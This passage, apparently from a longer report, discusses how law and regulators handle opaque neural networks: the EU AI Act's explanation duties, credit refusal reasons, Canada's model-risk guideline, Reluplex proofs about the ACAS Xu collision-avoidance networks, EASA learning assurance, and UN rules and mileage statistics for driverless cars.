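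| 86 | The organisation using the system, such as a bank | On request, give a person who suffers a seriously harmful decision a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A deep network can probably comply with Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 is about interpreting the output rather than the computation. A bank can interpret "12% risk of default" if the developer explains what the figure means, how accurate it has been for different groups and when it is unreliable. The developer must supply information that helps explain individual outputs only "where applicable". Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools but does not require them to be faithful. A developer could offer feature attributions and argue that they are enough.

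Such tools might not help the people overseeing the system. A loan officer looking at a bar chart of factors might do no better than the hospital clinicians who saw the age-biased model's heat maps.

Article 86 could cause more trouble for opaque models. It covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person makes the final choice, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If courts interpret "clear and meaningful" as strictly as the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR, banks will have to explain what the system actually did. A developer might then lawfully sell banks a network whose refusals they couldn't explain well enough to comply with Article 86. Those banks would have good reason to demand better explanations from the developer or buy a readable model instead.

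### What the EU postponed in 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, changed this. The EU explained that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies needed to run the system, making compliance more burdensome than expected.

The new start date for listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to the amended text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, Articles 13 and 14, and most duties of developers and users. The Act will mostly not apply to systems already in use before the new date unless someone significantly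 changes their design.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. Its present effect is unclear because it covers only high-risk systems on the Act's list, and the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that legislators chose which provisions to postpone and did not postpone Article 86. Few people may try to invoke it, because the duty to tell them that a high-risk system was involved has been postponed.

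The 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR, so someone in CK's position can still demand an explanation of a fully automated refusal. But if a bank employee approved the refusal, the applicant may have to wait for one.

### Accurate reasons for a wrong decision

A lender can comply with a duty to give reasons and still make a bad decision. Feature attribution shows which factors moved a score, but not whether they should have. Readable models have the same problem, although their users can at least see the rule and question it.

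Suppose a model learns that people who move house often are more likely to default, because most of the frequent movers in its data moved when they could not pay the rent. It then refuses a loan to a nurse who moves every year for hospital contracts, and the letter gives "length of residence" as the reason. The reason is accurate, but it doesn't show the nurse or a regulator that the model misjudges people who move for work. The lender may never find out either, because it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The pneumonia team's records had a similar gap, since they included no patients who had stayed at home.

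Most lending decisions are also guesses about individuals. If a lender refuses everyone with a 30% risk of default and its estimates are perfect, seven in ten of those people would have repaid. Their refusal letters could all give accurate reasons without showing which of them would have repaid.

The National Consumer Law Center's 2026 proposals would address part of this problem. The center warned the committee about black boxes with "a veneer of objectivity and certainty" that nobody may have validated. It wants Congress to require specific reasons, give people a right to dispute a refusal based on AI, and require routine checks that models are fair, produce replicable results and accurately predict risk. The GDPR already lets people contest many fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. A human reviewer could consider the nurse's explanation, which the model could not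 take into account.

One reply to the objection is that reasons were meant to serve purposes other than proving a decision right. The CFPB's 2022 circular described these purposes as discouraging discrimination and helping people improve their credit or correct mistakes. Reasons can work well for correcting mistakes, because an applicant whose letter cites a missed payment on a loan they never took out knows what to dispute. A right to challenge decisions would also be of little use without reasons.

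Another reply is that regulators should look for faulty models by comparing results across many people, as researchers did with COMPAS and Mirai. That would be a better way to find the nurse's problem than reading letters one at a time. But American regulators have given up one reason to make such comparisons. According to the summary on the CFPB's page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, in April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. If refusals for "length of residence" fell mainly on one ethnic group, the bureau would no longer treat that alone as a violation of the Act. According to GAO, the bureau accepted that its changes might make it harder for some consumers to get credit.

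The American duty also covers only credit. A landlord or bank that turns someone away because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied it, but does not have to give reasons for the refusal. If no such report was used, the law that requires naming the agency may not require any notice. The National Consumer Law Center wants to extend the duty to give reasons to rental housing and bank accounts. It cites a 2022 order requiring Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people after the bank wrongly froze or closed accounts, relying largely on automated fraud detection. Losing access to one's own money can be more serious than being refused a credit card.

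### Canada's rule for banks and insurers

Canada is preparing to regulate how financial institutions control their models, whether or not a customer asks for a reason. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as older statistical models.

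Under the guideline, an institution should keep a list of its models, rate the risk of each, have people independent of the developers review them, and monitor them in use. Riskier models should have stricter controls. Institutions should consider, among other things, how well people can explain a model, but there is no general requirement that models be readable, so a bank could use an opaque network if it could justify the risk to its supervisor.

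This guideline does not give refused applicants a letter or a right of appeal. But an independent reviewer could check whether borrowers who moved often defaulted as frequently as the model predicted, and so could find a fault that no refusal letter would reveal. The reviewer would have repayment records only for people who got a loan, so the bank might also have to lend to a few people the model would refuse and see how many repay.

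## Aircraft collision avoidance: approving a network without explaining it

Aviation regulators need good evidence before anyone relies on a system in flight, whereas a bank can afford some bad loans while it checks a model. For conventional aviation software, much of that evidence comes from records of how engineers wrote the program, but a learned network has no equivalent records.

### Tracing code to requirements

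Engineers of aircraft software start with requirements for the whole system and divide them into smaller ones until each is precise enough to program. For example, one requirement might be that the system must warn the pilot when another aircraft comes within 2,000 feet, and the matching code would compare the measured distance with 2,000. Under DO-178C, the main standard for such software, developers of critical programs must keep records that let an inspector trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and each line of code to the requirement it serves. Developers have to justify or remove code that serves no requirement.

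The program that runs a neural network passes this check easily, because it does little more than multiply and add. But the network's behaviour depends on its learned weights, and no requirement explains why one of them is 0.37. Testing has a similar problem. Inspectors of conventional software check that the tests have run every line of code, but a single input makes a network run nearly all of its code, so complete coverage reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle other inputs.

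*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calls certification based on requirements "unsuitable" for AI-based systems. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead kept requirements for the system as a whole and said that only the layers that learn need different methods. EASA's approach seems right, because a network can meet a requirement even if none of its weights corresponds to one.

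Outside aviation, many industries follow IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. In the 2010 edition, a table of software techniques lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at safety levels 2 to 4, the three strictest of four. The entry covers only that use, and a company may depart from it if it can justify doing so to the assessor, though engineers sometimes cite it as a ban on AI. The larger obstacle is that the standard offers no other way to get learned software approved.

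A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, starts to fill this gap by sorting AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, and for the third no known methods are enough. The report also describes ways to contain a network, such as a conventional program that supervises it and keeps its output within safe limits. But it offers only guidance, so a company can't have a product certified against it.

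### A two-gigabyte table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a favourable case for a neural network because people already knew what the network's answers should be. The system's developers computed which advice best balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

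Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The instruction with the lowest score is chosen. The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

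Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. If each layer has 50 units, it has about 13,300 parameters, far more than the pneumonia network's 600 but very few by modern standards.

Checking a network against every entry in the table would leave some inputs untested, because the network also accepts distances, angles and speeds between the entries. The system's developers had earlier tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered such testing insufficient to prove that a network has no faults, and wrote a program, described in *Reluplex*, that can check every input in a range.

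### How Reluplex proves a property

The hand-made XOR network shows how anyone can prove something about infinitely many inputs. Its output is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 × ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). Suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 1, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1. Call the sum of the inputs *s*. The first unit's output always equals *s*, but the second unit can be in either of two states:

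- If *s* is at most 1, the second unit is off, so the output is *s*, which is at most 1.
- If *s* is more than 1, the second unit is on, so the output is *s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*, which is less than 1.

The two cases cover every permitted input, so the claim is true. Within each case the network is a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether any input satisfies a set of linear conditions. But 300 units that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

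Reluplex avoids most of this work. It extends the simplex method by letting units temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing them one by one. Narrowing the possible range of each unit's input often settles whether the unit is on or off. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units determined the states of all the others.

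One property they checked is that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. They defined that situation with these inequalities:

1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800

−0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06

*ψ* ≥ 3.10

*v*(own) ≥ 980

*v*(intruder) ≥ 960

Here *ρ* is the distance in feet and the speeds are in feet per second. The angle *θ* is the intruder's direction in radians, with 0 meaning straight ahead. The angle *ψ* is its relative heading, where about 3.14 means the opposite direction to the drone's. Reluplex then adds the reverse of what the engineers want, that "clear of conflict" has a score no higher than any of the other four:

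score(clear) ≤ score(each turn)

If some input satisfies all these conditions, the program reports it as a counterexample. If no input does, the network has the property throughout the range. Reluplex found no counterexample to this property in any of the 42 networks tested. The tests took 7.8 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network.

### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues tested ten such properties, and the times varied widely. The table shows seven of them.

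| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Held in all | 7.8 hours |
| Never "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | Held in all | 3.5 hours |
| The score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Held in 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
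| "Clear" is never the worst choice in that situation | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 hours |
| Always "clear" if the intruder is far away and not ahead | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| Never a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | |
| Only "clear" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The 35 failures turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction, which can make "clear" the lowest-ranked choice even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement the engineers had set.

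The last failure was a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. But retraining changes the network's weights, so any earlier proofs would have to be run again.

Even a successful proof may not guarantee that the network's advice will prevent a collision. In the head-on case, the two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet apart they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees in that time. The proof shows that the network won't classify the situation as safe, but by then none of its possible instructions would make much difference. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with another that checks whether following the advice avoids a collision.

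Another weakness is that Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The program checked for accumulated error, but the researchers acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. An inspector relying on such a proof would want a second program to check it.

### How large a network can be

Before Reluplex, tools built to verify neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex's results partly answered safety specialists' old objection that nobody could prove how a network performs on every input. But the verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every network.

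Verification programs have improved a great deal since then. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. By 2025, α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, could handle some image networks with millions of parameters, partly by calculating limits on what each layer can output, which is much quicker than following every unit exactly. These networks are still small compared with the largest language models. Success also depends on the property and the range of inputs being checked, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to whether a network can be verified.

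Most proofs about image networks concern robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness at five points. At one of them, they used Reluplex to find a change of at most 0.05 in the network's inputs that altered the instruction, and to prove that no change of up to 0.025 would. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only in small networks.

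Deciding what to prove is the harder problem for networks that process images. Distance is one of ACAS Xu's inputs, so "an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a simple range. Nobody can write inequalities that pick out every camera image containing a pedestrian. A proof can show that a network will still detect the pedestrian in a particular photograph if the photograph is slightly brightened, but not that it recognises pedestrians in general.

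A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to specify. In a 1993 passage quoted by MIRI, Fox argued that the guarantees of formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards of actual use. If Pomerleau had proved that ALVINN steered correctly on every road with grass beside it, the vehicle would still have swerved at the bridge, which had no grass.

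### EASA's learning assurance

EASA examines how developers trained a network as well as what it does, an approach it calls learning assurance. Under its 2024 guidance, a company should show that its data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model works on data not used in training and remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions. For ACAS Xu, the training data came from a table whose coverage anyone can check. A company with a camera system that helps pilots land would have a harder task, since it would need images of many runways in fog, snow and darkness.

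Developers also have to define the conditions in which the system may operate. The learned part needs its own definition, called its operational design domain. For ALVINN, this could have been a dry four-lane highway with a grass median and no bridges. Such a limit works only if the driver or another system can tell when the vehicle is about to leave those conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method for defining these domains, because developers had no further guidance.

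EASA does ask for explanations, but what they should contain depends on who needs them. It defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators want a detailed account of the system's inner workings, while a pilot needs something useful in the time available. During a collision alert, a pilot with a few seconds to react could not use an attribution graph, but might use the intruder's position and the recommended turn.

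EASA also acknowledges in the guidance that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all its objectives, and that developers may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. For example, a conventional program could block a "clear of conflict" message whenever the measured distance is below a fixed limit. The requirement for that program is easy to trace, and the program works even if nobody knows why the network made its mistake.

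The company has to keep monitoring the system after approval. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they would detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour in service. The 2024 guidance also calls for recording data for this monitoring and for accident investigations, similar to what Alan Winfield wanted for robots.

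EASA was not ready to accept these methods for the most critical functions. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. In 2024 EASA said it would initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only if the learned parts were at level C or below. For systems that learn from unlabelled data, it would accept only level D.

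Regulators generally classify collision avoidance software on airliners as level B. A neural network classified at that level would have fallen outside EASA's 2024 limit, however many of its properties Reluplex had proved. EASA said it would revisit the limit as it gained experience.

### Aviation rules still in draft

The guidance is not law. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, they respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages. The second will adapt the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

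Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance document, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A drone that avoids collisions without supervision would count as advanced automation.

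The first approved products seem likely to perform more modest tasks. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to warn of runway overruns and the next to detect other aircraft. In its September 2026 paper, EASA said the industry was exploring AI assistance for aircrew, and named no approved product. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues tested were an early prototype. Aviation therefore has a detailed plan for approving networks that nobody can fully explain, but little experience of carrying it out.

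### Cars: a safety case instead of a proof

Driverless cars already carry passengers, although their networks are much larger than ACAS Xu's, work on camera images and other raw data, and have no table of correct answers for every street. Regulators rely mainly on a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

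A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car will stop for pedestrians at night. It could support the claim with test-track results, simulations of unusual clothing and weather, and records from real streets. It would also have to show what happens if a camera fails. A regulator can reject the argument if the evidence is weak, even if the car passed every test.

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, use credible tests, monitor performance on the road and record safety data in the vehicle. The driverless system must pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase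 Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes from the draft.

None of these duties requires a manufacturer to explain how its network turns an image into a decision to brake. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the rules "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The rules are close to what the Edinburgh researchers proposed to the House of Lords, but they rely less on standard tests. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

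A safety case can cover more situations than a fixed test, which is easy to apply but also easy to train for. However, the manufacturer writes the safety case and supplies much of the evidence, so the result depends on how well regulators can challenge it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that official guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in mid-2026.

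Someone must also decide which hazards the argument has to cover. In May 2026, experts working on the regulation discussed a proposal to count animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviour as a situation to consider, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. ACAS Xu's engineers had a similar problem on a smaller scale when they wrote a property that 35 sound networks failed.

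The forum adopted two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale, while a Global Technical Regulation gives countries such as the United States a basis for national rules. UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month, but a summary accompanying The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because such regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption.

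### How much a safe mile proves

Mileage is the most intuitive evidence in a safety case, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a car has a constant chance *p* of failing in each mile, and that miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

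(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Even if we count the 21 miles ALVINN drove after its repair as free of failures, they rule out only failure rates above roughly one every seven miles.

In the United States, slightly more than one person dies in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet has no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars driving 200 miles a day would take about four years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash in that time would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Less serious crashes are more common, so a company can measure their rate much sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones.

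The same formula applies to ACAS Xu's 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were a random sample of real ones and the system had handled all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be one in 500,000. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this from flight experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so certification has always relied on examining the design as well.

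Real miles are not independent either. A million miles on sunny streets in one city provide little evidence about driving in snow, and a fault that appears only at a certain kind of junction may affect every car in the fleet. An update can change the failure rate, so miles driven with the old software count fully only if the company can show that the relevant behaviour stayed the same. These miles also lack a randomly assigned control group, which the Swedish mammography trial had, so a fair comparison with human drivers has to allow for differences in roads, weather and time of day.

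Simulation can supply billions of extra miles and repeat a dangerous situation with small variations, but its results are only as informative as the simulator is realistic. The UN rules therefore set credibility criteria for virtual tests and require monitoring after release. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning but said they should not be taken as "definitive validation" of the technology. Much of the evidence about the rarest and most serious failures will come from cars already on public roads.
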